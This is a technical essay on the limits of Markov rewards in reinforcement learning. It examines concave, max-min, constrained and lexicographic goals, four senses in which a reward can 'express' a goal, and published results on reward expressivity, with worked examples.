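Another common goal is to make the worst of several outcomes as good as possible. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions. The first action gives one person a reward of 1 at each step, and the second gives the same reward to another person. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, their normalised expected returns are p and 1−p. The smaller of the two is 0.5 if the agent tosses a fair coin and 0 if it always takes the same action. The minimum of several linear functions is concave and piecewise linear.

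*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example with three actions, whose rewards for the two objectives are (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). The best deterministic policy always takes the third action, and its worst normalised return is 1. Choosing the first two actions with equal probability gives each objective 1.5.

The corner test for smooth scores fails here because of the tent shape. Starting from the third action, a small move towards either of the others lowers the worst return, so checking only those two moves would make the third action look optimal. Moving towards both at once raises the worst return. If the third action gave (2,2) instead, it would be better than any mixture of the others, and the best policy would be deterministic.

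The equal mixture beats the original third action on both objectives. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern in a task where one objective is mission success.

An agent that chooses between two deterministic policies at the start of each episode, with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, has a better average on both objectives than a third deterministic policy. If the goal were a weighted sum of the objectives, one of the two mixed policies would do at least as well as the mixture. Under a max-min goal, the mixture can be strictly better than both.

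The same paper warns that outcomes under such a mixture vary widely, and that a more consistent deterministic policy may be preferable for many problems. This variation also matters for fairness. In the three-action example, an agent could toss a coin once and then repeat the chosen action forever. The two objectives would have equal expected returns, but in every run one would receive all the reward and the other none.

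A worst-case goal can also concern how well an agent covers its options. *Multi-User Reinforcement Learning with Low Rank Rewards* (2022) considers one state with d actions, each with its own feature vector, and scores a policy by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from these vectors. Here, that eigenvalue is the probability of the least likely action. Choosing uniformly gives 1/d, while any deterministic policy gives 0 if d > 1.

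In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), the worst case comes from an adversary who partly controls the agent's action. The agent chooses a number a and the adversary chooses a number b, both between −1 and 1, and the reward is the square of (1−α)a + αb. Suppose α is 0.25. If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, and the reward is 0.25. If the agent chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't predict the sign of a, and the expected reward is at least 0.5625. Unlike in the other examples, the agent needs randomness here because the adversary can respond to its policy.

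In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train fair policies using welfare functions that fall between the average and the worst case. Each function sorts the expected returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest return. One motivating example is a healthcare policy that should improve patient outcomes overall while treating demographic groups equally. In the two-person example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, either deterministic policy has a welfare of 0.3, while choosing between them with a fair coin gives 0.5. With equal weights, all policies would score 0.5, so randomising would not help.

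Siddique and colleagues argue that stochastic policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, and that policies with a memory of past rewards can be fairer than memoryless ones. In a finite, fully observed environment, however, the second claim holds only if the memoryless policies are deterministic. Their welfare function depends only on expected returns, and a memoryless stochastic policy can reproduce the occupancy measure of any policy with memory, so it can achieve the same welfare.

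## In what sense does no Markov reward express such a goal?

Every Markov reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but some goals do not. Zahavy and colleagues combine these two facts in Lemma 1 of their paper: there is an environment and a concave goal for which no Markov reward has the same set of optimal occupancies as the goal. (They write the goal as a convex cost to minimise, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.)

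Suppose some Markov reward had the same optimal occupancies as the goal. At least one deterministic policy is optimal for the reward, so it would also be optimal for the goal. But if the goal is to maximise entropy over state-action pairs, and the agent has a choice somewhere, no deterministic policy is optimal, so no such reward exists.

Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) repeat the result as Lemma 4 of *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*. They take it to mean that redefining the reward cannot, in general, turn a problem with a concave score into an ordinary reward problem.

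Because the lemma is qualified by "in general", a single example is enough to prove it. Many convex problems can be formulated with stationary rewards, so the abstract of the 2021 paper is too broad when it describes them as a class that "cannot be formulated using stationary reward functions". Linear scores, which are concave, are one example. Another is the concave score −(d(L) − 0.9)² in the fork at γ = 0.9. The occupancy of L never exceeds 0.9 there, so this score always rises with d(L), and a reward of 1 per step in L ranks all policies exactly as the score does.

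The lemma also tacitly assumes that a reward expresses a goal only if the two have exactly the same optimal occupancies. Neither paper gives an argument for this premise. It requires every policy that is best for the goal to be optimal for the reward, and every policy that is optimal for the reward to be best for the goal. The proof uses only the second requirement, so it proves a stronger result than the lemma. If a goal has no deterministic optimum, then every Markov reward has some optimal policy that is not best for the goal. But the proof does not rule out a reward for which the best policy is one of several optimal policies.

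### Four senses of "express"

There are at least four reasonable things to ask of a reward, and people need different ones for different purposes.

In the inclusion sense, a reward expresses a goal if at least one policy that is best for the goal is also optimal for the reward. This is enough for someone who observes a policy and looks for a reward that could explain it.

In the guarantee sense, a reward expresses a goal only if every policy that is optimal for the reward is also best for the goal. An engineer who gives a reward to an optimiser needs this guarantee, because the optimiser may return any optimal policy.

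The equality sense requires the reward and the goal to have exactly the same optimal occupancies. This is the sense in Lemma 1.

In the ranking sense, the reward and the goal must put all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. This matters if training stops before it reaches an optimal policy, as it often does.

The table gives the exact condition for each sense. G is the set of occupancies that are best for the goal, and I assume G is not empty. O(r) is the set of occupancies that are optimal for a reward r, and r·d denotes the normalised value Σ r(s,a) d(s,a).

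| Sense | Requirement | Possible exactly when | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | O(r) and G overlap | Always | A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so O(r) = K |
| Guarantee | O(r) lies inside G | Some deterministic policy is best for the goal | O(r) always contains a vertex; conversely, some reward makes any given vertex its only optimum |
| Equality | O(r) = G | G is a face of K | The faces of K are exactly the sets O(r) |
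| Ranking | r·d and f(d) put all of K in the same order | f is a strictly increasing function of a linear score | If the orders agree, f(d) depends only on r·d and rises with it; the converse is immediate |

For the guarantee row, the reward is 0 for the chosen policy's action in each state and −1 for every other action, as in Skalse and Abate's proposition. Under this reward, that policy's occupancy is the only optimal one.

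The senses in the table get stricter from top to bottom. Identical orders have the same top elements, so ranking implies equality. Equality implies a guarantee, and a guarantee implies inclusion because every reward has at least one optimal policy.

A Markov reward can therefore express a goal with no deterministic optimum in the inclusion sense, but not in the guarantee, equality or ranking senses. In the guarantee sense, a suitable reward exists if and only if some deterministic policy is best. In the equality and ranking senses, a suitable reward exists only if some deterministic policy is best, but that condition isn't always enough. It is enough for equality when only one occupancy is best, as with every strictly concave goal, because a single point is a face exactly when it is a vertex.

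Skalse and Abate point out that if a task is just a single deterministic policy, some reward always makes that policy optimal, and even uniquely optimal, so the question of what rewards can express becomes trivial. They prefer the ranking sense because the best policy is often impossible to find in a complex environment such as a robotics problem. The reward must then correctly rank the policies that training does find.

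They also give an example that shows the difference between making a policy optimal and making it the only optimal policy. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. They conclude that Markov rewards cannot encourage stochastic policies, which is right if "encourage" means to rank them above all others. But a constant reward still makes the equal mixture optimal, along with every other policy.

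### Rankings and sets of policies

Skalse and Abate's first theorem concerns goals that depend only on the expected returns of several rewards. If any Markov reward ranks policies the same way as such a goal, then so does some weighted sum of the original rewards.

The max-min goal with two people shows how restrictive this is. Their returns are p and 1−p, so every weighted sum is a straight line in p. The smaller of the two returns rises until p = 0.5 and then falls, so no weighted sum puts the policies in the right order, and by the theorem no other Markov reward does either.

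Skalse and Abate derive from this theorem that no Markov reward can rank policies by their worst return, unless one of the original rewards has the lowest return under every policy. There is at least one more exception. Suppose the second reward is always twice the first, and the first has a positive return under some policies and a negative one under others. Neither reward then has the lowest return under every policy, but the worst return still rises whenever the first reward's return does, so the first reward ranks all policies correctly.

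They explain the result informally by saying that the best max-min policy may have to remember how much of each reward it has already collected. Like the similar claim by Siddique and colleagues, this holds only if the agent must act deterministically.

Roijers and colleagues ask for more than the right order in a 2013 survey of multi-objective problems, which Szepesvári describes in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. They require a single reward under which the value of every policy equals its score. This is possible only if the score is linear on K, so such conversions hardly ever work. The score −(d(L) − 0.9)² in the fork fails this requirement, although a reward can rank policies in the same order. Szepesvári calls the requirement a rather specific interpretation of the reward hypothesis.

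Other definitions lie between inclusion and equality. Skalse and Abate describe a 2022 paper by Miura in which a task consists of some good policies and some bad ones. A reward expresses the task if all the good policies and none of the bad ones are optimal. Such a reward exists exactly when the smallest face of K containing all the good policies contains no bad ones.

In the fork, no Markov reward can express the goal that the coin toss is good and always going left is bad, because the only face that contains the coin toss is the whole segment. Constraints can separate the two policies. If L and R must each have an occupancy of at least 0.45, only the coin toss qualifies. Miura proves that constraints can express strictly more tasks of this kind than Markov rewards can.

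### What goes wrong when the senses are mixed

Çelikok and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. They conclude from Lemma 4 that some policies that are best for a concave goal "cannot be induced by" Markov reward functions.

This conclusion does not follow, because Lemma 4 concerns equality, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually requires only inclusion, meaning that the observed policy is among the optimal ones. Constant rewards always meet this requirement, including under the new definition that Çelikok and colleagues propose, which allows the reward to depend on the occupancy measure as well as on the state and action.

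Their more specific claim, that the observer may be unable to recover the true reward, is correct. In their example, a ship's captain can sail to one of three ports worth 10, 5 and 1, and entering shark-infested waters carries a penalty of 100. The only optimal policy is to take a direct route to the best port. But this captain is under a heavy mental load and likely to make mistakes, so the captain takes a more forgiving route to the second-best port, wandering somewhat on the way.

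An observer who assumes that the captain maximises expected reward will rule out the true rewards, even with unlimited data. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the captain values, but it differs from having no reward that fits, because some other Markov rewards do fit the captain's behaviour.

### Rewards that make the stochastic policy optimal

A good reply to Lemma 1 is that a well-chosen reward can make the stochastic policy optimal. A constant reward does this, but it contains no information about the goal. The slope of the goal at its optimum is a more promising choice.

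Suppose that f is concave and differentiable, and that d\* is its best occupancy. The gradient of f at d\*, written ∇f(d\*), has one entry for each state-action pair. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes as that pair's occupancy increases. Once d\* is known, these entries are fixed numbers, so they form a Markov reward:

r\*(s,a) = ∂f/∂d(s,a), evaluated at d\*.

The occupancy d\* is optimal for this reward. If some other occupancy d had a higher value, r\*·(d − d\*) would be positive. This is the initial slope of f along the straight line from d\* to d, which lies entirely in K. A small step along that line would therefore raise the score, so d\* would not be the best occupancy after all.

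Other policies are optimal for r\* too. Let F be the smallest face of K that contains d\*. Then d\* is a mixture of all the vertices of F, each with a positive weight. By the earlier argument about averages, every vertex of F is optimal, and so is every policy whose occupancy lies in F. If d\* lies in the interior of K, then F is K and every policy is optimal.

Maximum entropy over state-action pairs is an example, because the best policy takes every available action in every state it can reach. Its gradient reward gives every policy the same value. So does any other Markov reward that makes this policy optimal, because the argument about averages did not depend on r\* being a gradient.

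For example, suppose the goal in the fork is to maximise state entropy. The slope of the entropy with respect to a state's occupancy d is −ln d − 1. The −1 can be dropped because adding the same number to every reward changes the value of every policy equally. The table shows the rewards given by the slope at different policies, with γ = 0.9. The start state has the same reward for both actions.

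| Policy at which the slope is taken | Reward per step in L | Reward per step in R | Optimal policy for these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.49 | 0.819 | 0.779 | Always left |
| p = 0.5 | 0.799 | 0.799 | Any |
| p = 0.51 | 0.779 | 0.819 | Always right |
| p = 0.9 | 0.211 | 2.408 | Always right |

At p = 0.5, L and R have the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin toss to always going left. At p = 0.51, the agent spends slightly more time in L than in R, so the reward for R is slightly higher. An agent that maximises reward then goes right every time.

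A good estimate of the best policy doesn't help much here. The policy with p = 0.51 has an entropy within 0.0002 of the maximum, but the optimal policy for its gradient reward has the lowest entropy of all, 0.325 compared with 0.949. Calculating the gradient reward at the exact optimum isn't much use either, because anyone who knows d\* can already derive the best policy from it.

The ties need not include every policy. The earlier max-min example has one state and three actions, with rewards of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1) for the two objectives. The minimum of the two returns has no gradient where they are equal, but a weighted sum of the two rewards can be used instead. The equal mixture of the first two actions is optimal for that sum only if both objectives have the same weight. With weights of one half, the actions are worth 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so all mixtures of the first two actions tie and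 any policy that uses the third does worse.

This reward correctly rules out the third action, but it does not determine how the agent should divide its time between the other two. An agent that always takes one of them makes no progress on the other objective.

Zahavy and colleagues consider a similar reply before stating Lemma 1. They rewrite the problem as a game in which one player chooses an occupancy and another chooses a cost for each state-action pair. For a differentiable goal, the optimal costs are the entries of the gradient at the best occupancy, up to sign. They use Lemma 1 to argue that finding these costs first and then solving an ordinary reward problem does not work in general. This conclusion is correct in the guarantee sense, which is the relevant one here.

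### Testing a policy against its own gradient

Gradient rewards are more useful for testing whether a policy is best. A concave function never rises above its tangent planes, so for any two occupancies d and d′,

f(d′) ≤ f(d) + ∇f(d)·(d′ − d).

If d is optimal for the reward ∇f(d), the last term is never positive, so no d′ has a higher score than d. The earlier argument about small steps gives the converse. A policy is therefore best for f exactly when it is optimal for its own gradient reward.

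Applying this to deterministic policies shows that a Markov reward can express a smooth concave goal in the guarantee sense if and only if some deterministic policy is optimal for its own gradient reward.

Suppose the score in the fork is −(d(L) − 0.45)². Its gradient reward is −2(d(L) − 0.45) per step in L and 0 everywhere else. If the agent always goes left, d(L) is 0.9 and the reward in L is −0.9, so going right would be better. If it always goes right, d(L) is 0 and the reward in L is +0.9, so going left would be better. Both deterministic policies fail the test, and no Markov reward guarantees the best score.

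For the score −(d(L) − 0.9)², the gradient reward at "always left" is 0 in every state. Always going left is optimal for this reward, so it passes the test and is the best policy for the score. But every other policy is optimal for this reward too, so the reward can't be used to train a policy to always go left. A reward of 1 per step in L could be used for that.

The test has two conditions:

- The score must be concave. For the convex score (d(L) − 0.45)², the gradient at p = 0.5 is 0, so the coin toss is optimal for its own gradient reward even though it has the lowest possible score.
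- The gradient must be finite at the policy being tested. The slope of entropy is infinite at zero, so a policy that never takes an available action has an infinite gradient reward for that action. Smoothing the entropy, as Hazan and colleagues do, avoids this.

Çelikok and colleagues turn the test into a number called exploitability, which is the value of the best policy under the reward ∇f(d) minus the value of d under the same reward. It is zero exactly when d is best for f. Calculating it requires solving one ordinary reward problem and evaluating one policy, without comparing the policy with every other vertex of K.

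By the inequality above, a policy's exploitability is also an upper limit on the gap between its score and the best score. The limit can be loose. In the fork with state entropy, the policy with p = 0.51 has an exploitability of about 0.018, which is about a hundred times its actual loss.

They take the test from Geist and colleagues, who interpret a concave goal as a game played by a very large population. Each member earns a reward that depends on how often the population as a whole visits each state and takes each action. In the fork, L becomes less rewarding as it becomes more crowded. When the population is split evenly, nobody gains or loses by switching sides, because one person has no effect on the crowd. The even split is therefore an equilibrium, but the rewards at that point give a single agent no reason to prefer tossing a coin to always choosing the same side.

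### Why Lagrange multipliers fail in the same way

Constrained problems lead to the same kind of tie. A standard way to handle a constraint is to add the constrained reward r₁, multiplied by a weight λ called a Lagrange multiplier, to the main reward r₀. With the right λ, the best allowed policy is optimal for the combined reward r₀ + λr₁. But solving the ordinary reward problem with that λ may not produce this policy, because other policies can tie with it.

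In Szepesvári's example with one state and two actions, the agent must take the first action at least half the time, even though it earns less reward. The Lagrange multiplier is a bonus of 1 for taking that action, which makes all policies tie. The agent never takes the first action if the bonus is smaller, and always takes it if the bonus is larger. No bonus makes taking the first action half the time the only optimal policy.

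His two-state example has the same multiplier. With λ = 1, the two rewards for moving right cancel, so moving is worth the same as staying on the left. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, every policy has a combined value of 0.4, including always moving right, which breaks the constraint.

An optimal policy for the combined reward does not necessarily solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári calls the assumption that it does "the scalarization fallacy". Some deterministic policy is always optimal for the combined reward, but in some constrained problems every deterministic policy is worse than the best stochastic one. A solution's combined value must also stay the same if the multiplier is changed in response to the policy. In the one-state example, only the policy that takes the first action half the time meets this condition.

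He states a theorem, which he credits to Altman's book, that one cannot recast constrained problems as ordinary ones with "identical state-action spaces". The qualifier matters because extra states can remove the need for a stochastic policy. In the fork, suppose a fair coin lands before the agent moves and the state records the result. If the reward is 1 for going left after heads or right after tails, and 0 for everything else, the optimal policy is deterministic, but the coin's randomness makes the only optimal occupancy an even split of time between L and R.

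Szepesvári's doubts about the reward hypothesis rest on his conclusion that, for problems with constraints, "combining the rewards alone will be insufficient". This is right in the guarantee sense for constrained problems with no deterministic optimum, but too broad for the rest. In his two-state example, the main reward alone produces the best policy whenever the agent starts on the left at most half the time.

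He also shows that ordinary methods remain useful if the multiplier keeps changing during training. It rises while the agent violates the constraint and falls while the agent more than satisfies it. The outcome depends on whether the agent or the multiplier adjusts faster.

In a noiseless simulation of the one-state example, he first changes the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly, with step sizes of 1/k and 1/√k after k updates. The policy oscillates, then settles at one half. When he swaps the step sizes, the multiplier settles at its correct value, but the policy keeps swinging between its two deterministic extremes.

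Szepesvári says that nearly all papers using two speeds for learning with constraints choose the arrangement in which the policy keeps swinging. He says he had not seen a complete analysis of the arrangement that worked in his simulation.

### Changing the reward and averaging the policies

Zahavy and colleagues avoid the harm from these swings by keeping the average of the policies instead of the last one. One version of their method works like Hazan and colleagues' entropy algorithm. Each round adds an optimal policy for a new reward, the gradient of the goal at the average occupancy so far. With suitable learning methods, the average occupancy approaches the best one, with an error at most proportional to 1/√n after n rounds. In the fork with the score −(d(L) − 0.45)², suppose the first policy goes left and ties also go left. The policies then alternate between left and right, and after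 101 rounds their average goes left with probability 0.505, although each policy on its own has the worst possible score. This does not contradict Lemma 1, because the reward changes from round to round and no single Markov reward produces the result. The title "Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs" means that any algorithm for maximising ordinary rewards can serve as a subroutine for solving convex problems.

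The result applies to the average, so an agent that keeps only the final policy may do badly. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* also gives its guarantee for a mixture of policies. Each of its updates uses a reward that depends on the current occupancy, which the algorithm must estimate from data.

The convergence guarantee also requires a concave goal. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) uses gradient rewards to train a set of policies that behave as differently as possible while each remains nearly optimal for a given task. Its measure of difference is not concave, so the guarantee does not apply, and the evidence that the method works is experimental.

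## Does a deterministic optimum show that a Markov reward exists?

A deterministic optimum shows that a Markov reward exists only in the guarantee sense. For any deterministic occupancy, some reward makes it the only optimum. The equality sense can fail because a goal may have several best deterministic policies that no reward can make optimal together without also making worse policies optimal. The ranking sense can fail even when the only best policy is deterministic, because there may be no reward that puts the remaining policies in the right order.

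### Tasks made up of deterministic policies

The task of always moving in the same direction also appears in the work of Abel and colleagues, who set it in a grid. If the agent may start in any cell, any reward that makes all four straight policies optimal also makes every other policy optimal, including one that zigzags.

The example depends on where the agent can start. If it always starts in the same cell, away from the walls, a reward of 0 for moving straight away from that cell and −1 for everything else makes exactly the straight runs optimal. Abel and colleagues use a single start state. Their claim is still literally true in that case, but only because changing the "always left" policy in cells the agent never reaches doesn't change the policy's value.

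Their second example does not have this weakness. It resembles XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose the agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and can take action a or b in each. The task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. Write ab for the policy that takes a in the first state and b in the second. The acceptable policies are ab and ba, and the unacceptable ones are aa and bb. Between them, ab and ba take each action once in each state, and so do aa and bb. Therefore, for every Markov reward,

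V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb).

If ab and ba are both optimal, neither value on the right can exceed either value on the left, so all four are equal. Abel and colleagues point out that changing the transition probabilities or discount factor does not help. If both acceptable policies visit both states, both actions have a gap of zero in both states. If one of them never visits the second state, it has the same value as an unacceptable policy that differs only in that state.

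They also consider a weaker requirement, under which acceptable policies may have different values as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. The XOR task fails this too, because the two acceptable policies would each need a higher value than either unacceptable one, yet the two pairs must have the same sum. The weaker requirement can be met for the task "anything except bb", though. If aa, ab and ba had equal values, bb would have that value as well, but rewarding a more than b in both states puts bb last.

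These results don't depend on randomness, since the acceptable policies and the policies they must outperform are all deterministic. A designer who would accept either ab or ba could reward ab alone. The impossibility arises only when the reward must make both optimal.

Abel and Ho informally restate the 2021 theorem as the claim that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. The original theorem establishes this only for some environments. The stronger version is false because, in an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies. In that case K is a simplex (a segment, a triangle, or a higher-dimensional equivalent), and any set of its corners is the full set of corners of some face. In the XOR environment K is a rectangle with ab and ba at opposite corners,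 so no face has only those two corners.

### A test for whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It first computes the occupancies of the acceptable policies. It then does the same for the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. The unknowns are the rewards r(s,a) and a margin ε. The algorithm looks for the largest ε such that

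- r·d is the same for all acceptable policies, and
- r·d is lower by at least ε for every fringe policy.

This is a linear program. The rewards are kept within a fixed range because otherwise doubling them would double ε. A suitable reward exists exactly when the largest ε is above zero.

Checking the fringe is enough because one can improve any suboptimal policy by changing its action in a single state. A chain of such improvements from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through the fringe. If every fringe policy is worse than the acceptable ones, so is every policy earlier in the chain.

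The fringe has at most |S|(|A|−1) members per acceptable policy. Abel and colleagues put the limit at |A|, which is too low, but the linear program still has polynomial size. They also prove that the efficiency depends on letting rewards take any value. If every reward must be 0 or 1, for example, deciding whether any reward function satisfies a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard.

Abel and colleagues used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They then varied six features, including the number of states and the size of the sets. In nearly all settings, some sets could not be expressed by a Markov reward. The expressible share fell as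 the sets grew and as the policies within a set differed more, although they caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

One can predict the share of expressible pairs by counting. If every policy visits every state, two deterministic policies must differ in exactly one state to be the only optimal ones. If they differed in more, policies that combined their choices would also be optimal. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, and each differs in exactly one state from 8 of the other 80, so 10% of pairs are expressible.

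A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same states and actions, but in which the actions have opposite effects. Some reward expresses the task in each environment, but no single reward expresses it in both. Their proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If it can also depend on the action, the example no longer works, because a reward of 0 for acceptable actions and −1 for all other actions expresses the task in both environments. They suspect that other examples would still work with such rewards.

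### Visiting two states equally often

The tasks so far are lists of policies, but a score on occupancies can fail in the same way. Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or switch in each. It starts in A or B with equal probability. The goal is to spend equal time in both, and the score is −|d(A) − d(B)|, where d(A) and d(B) are the occupancies of the two states.

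Let p be the probability of switching in A and q the probability of switching in B. If both states have a frequency of 1/2, the flow constraint for A becomes

1/2 = (1−γ)/2 + (γ/2)(1 − p + q),

which holds exactly when p = q. Conversely, if p = q, frequencies of 1/2 satisfy the constraints for both states, and the constraints have only one solution. The agent therefore visits the states equally often exactly when it is equally likely to switch in each. The table shows the four deterministic policies at γ = 0.9.

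| Action in A | Action in B | Frequency of A | Frequency of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch | Switch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay | Switch | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Switch | Stay | 0.05 | 0.95 |

"Always stay" and "always switch" both reach the best possible score. An agent that always stays spends each run in a single state, so the even split across runs comes entirely from the random start, while an agent that always switches divides its time almost evenly within each run.

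K has two dimensions here, since d has four entries and must satisfy two equations. It has the shape of a kite. "Always stay" and "always switch" are opposite corners, and the best occupancies are exactly the points on the diagonal between them. The other two policies are the ends of the other diagonal. The diagonals cross, which gives an equation that every Markov reward obeys:

½ V(stay in A, switch in B) + ½ V(switch in A, stay in B) = 0.95 V(always stay) + 0.05 V(always switch).

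If a Markov reward makes both "always stay" and "always switch" optimal, it must also make the two policies on the left optimal, even though each spends 95% of its time in one state. So no Markov reward has exactly the same optimal occupancies as the goal, and none can rank policies correctly. A reward of 0 for staying and −1 for switching still guarantees an even split, because "always stay" is its only optimal policy.

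### Strictly concave goals

A strictly concave goal has only one best occupancy, so if that occupancy is deterministic, a Markov reward can express the goal in the equality sense. But if K has two or more dimensions, no Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as the goal, wherever its optimum lies.

To prove this, take any reward and any point in the interior of K. Fixing the value removes at most one dimension and K has at least two, so K contains a line segment through that point on which the reward gives every policy the same value. A strictly concave goal cannot rank all these policies equally, because if two points have equal scores, the point halfway between them has a higher score. The two rankings therefore differ.

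The goal of imitating a deterministic expert can have a deterministic optimum even when no Markov reward matches the goal's ranking. Suppose the expert in the two-door environment opens both doors, and the goal is to minimise the squared distance between the agent's occupancy and the expert's. The only optimal policy is to copy the expert. At γ = 0.9, an agent that opens the first door but never the second has a squared distance of 0.0162, as does an agent that opens the first door with probability 0.331 and then always opens the second. A Markov reward that matches the goal's ranking must give these two agents the same value, so it must also give that value to an agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide which of them to copy. But this third agent has a squared distance of 0.0108, so the goal ranks it higher.

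The theorem does not apply to the fork because the fork's K has one dimension. The square root of p is strictly concave, but it increases with p, so a reward of 1 per step in L ranks policies correctly. More generally, a strictly concave goal on a line segment is expressible in the ranking sense exactly when its optimum is at one end, since it then rises or falls along the whole segment.

It also matters whether the objective is strictly concave. The square root of a non-negative expected return is concave in any number of dimensions and ranks policies in the same order as the return, but the square root is not strictly concave if different occupancies have the same return.

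### Several objectives

When a goal depends only on the expected returns of several rewards, Skalse and Abate's first theorem implies that a new reward can rank policies correctly only if a weighted sum of the originals can. If two occupancies have the same return under each original reward, the goal ranks them equally, so the new reward must too. Moving through K in any direction that leaves all the original returns unchanged therefore leaves the new return unchanged, and by linear algebra the new return must be a weighted sum of the original ones plus a constant.

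Their proof relies on a lemma that the set of occupancies is open, meaning it doesn't include its boundary. K does include its boundary, but the proof needs only a starting point in the interior, so the theorem still holds. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, which gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

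One of Skalse and Abate's applications is a lexicographic goal, which ranks policies by one return and uses another only to break ties, such as safety first and then speed. Such a goal always has a deterministic optimum. The safest policies form a face of K, and the fastest of these form a smaller face, so some reward makes exactly these policies optimal. But Skalse and Abate prove that no reward ranks all policies correctly, except in degenerate cases such as two returns that always give the same ranking.

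For example, suppose an environment has one state and three actions. The safe action gives 1 unit of safety, the fast action gives 1 unit of speed, and the idle action gives neither. Adding safety to 0.1 times speed gives rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, which rank the three deterministic policies correctly. Now compare two stochastic policies:

| Policy | Safety | Speed | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
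| Half safe, half idle | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 49% safe, 51% fast | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.541 |

The goal ranks the half-idle policy higher because it is slightly safer, but the combined reward ranks it lower. A smaller positive weight on speed still misranks some policies whose safety is closer together, and a weight of zero doesn't break ties. Stochastic policies therefore matter to the ranking even though a deterministic policy is best.

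Another application is a goal that counts how many returns reach a given threshold. With a single threshold, a deterministic policy that maximises the return is among the best. But the count takes only whole-number values, while the value of a Markov reward varies continuously between its minimum and maximum over K. The goal and the reward can therefore rank policies the same way only if every policy has the same count.

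Skalse and Abate's remark that a max-min goal may need a policy with memory applies only to deterministic agents, and even perfect memory may not be enough for them. Suppose an agent chooses at each step between a unit of one reward and a unit of another. Tossing a fair coin at each step needs no memory and gives both returns a normalised value of 0.5, the highest possible minimum. A deterministic agent that alternates does slightly worse at γ = 0.9, with returns of 0.526 and 0.474. If γ is below 0.5, no deterministic agent can match the coin toss even with perfect memory, because the first step carries more than half of the total weight. The remark would fit the goal of maximising the expected value of the smaller return within each run, where memory can help the agent even out the returns.

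### Attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate also ask whether a Markov reward can make an agent cautious. Someone might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Always taking the 5 is a deterministic policy, and when there is only one choice to make, rewarding the safe action can make that policy optimal. The usual model of such caution is more general and applies a concave function, such as the logarithm, to the total reward of each run.

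No new Markov reward can reproduce this transformation in general. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all infinite sequences of state-action pairs in the same order have returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. This rules out the logarithm and the other standard risk-averse functions.

They leave open whether the theorem needs a limit on γ. It does. Suppose there is one state with three actions, and γ = 0.1. Under rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the first step at which two sequences differ decides which has the higher return. The rewards at that step differ by at least 1, while all later steps together, discounted to that step, can make a difference of at most 0.22. Under rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the later steps can make a difference of at most 0.33, so the first difference still decides. Both rewards therefore rank all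 sequences in the same order, but multiplying by one constant and adding another cannot turn 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 3.

The theorem covers all sequences, including those that cannot happen in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the return in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state and the state therefore records everything that has happened. They object that designing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in other environments.

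### Rewards with several dimensions

The XOR task can be expressed if the reward has more than one component. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives each action a list of rewards and accepts a policy if its discounted total under each reward reaches a set threshold. For the XOR task, action a earns (0, 0) and action b earns (1, −1), with thresholds of 2 and −8. At γ = 0.9 the discount weights of all steps add up to 10, and the thresholds require the steps where the agent takes b to contribute between 2 and 8 of that. In the alternating environment, ab totals about 4.7 under the first reward and ba about 5.3, so both are acceptable. The policies aa and bb total 0 and 10, so neither is acceptable.

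Miura proves that, for finite lists of good and bad policies, suitable thresholds exist exactly when no bad policy's occupancy is a mixture of the good policies' occupancies. When they exist, one threshold per bad policy is enough. If all the policies are deterministic, the condition holds whenever no good policy has the same occupancy as a bad one, because a corner of K is never a mixture of other points. This removes every failure of this kind that Abel and colleagues found among sets of deterministic policies, except those caused by states the agent never visits.

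Thresholds also solve the even-visiting problem. If A and B must each have a frequency of at least 0.5, the accepted policies are exactly those on the diagonal between "always stay" and "always switch".

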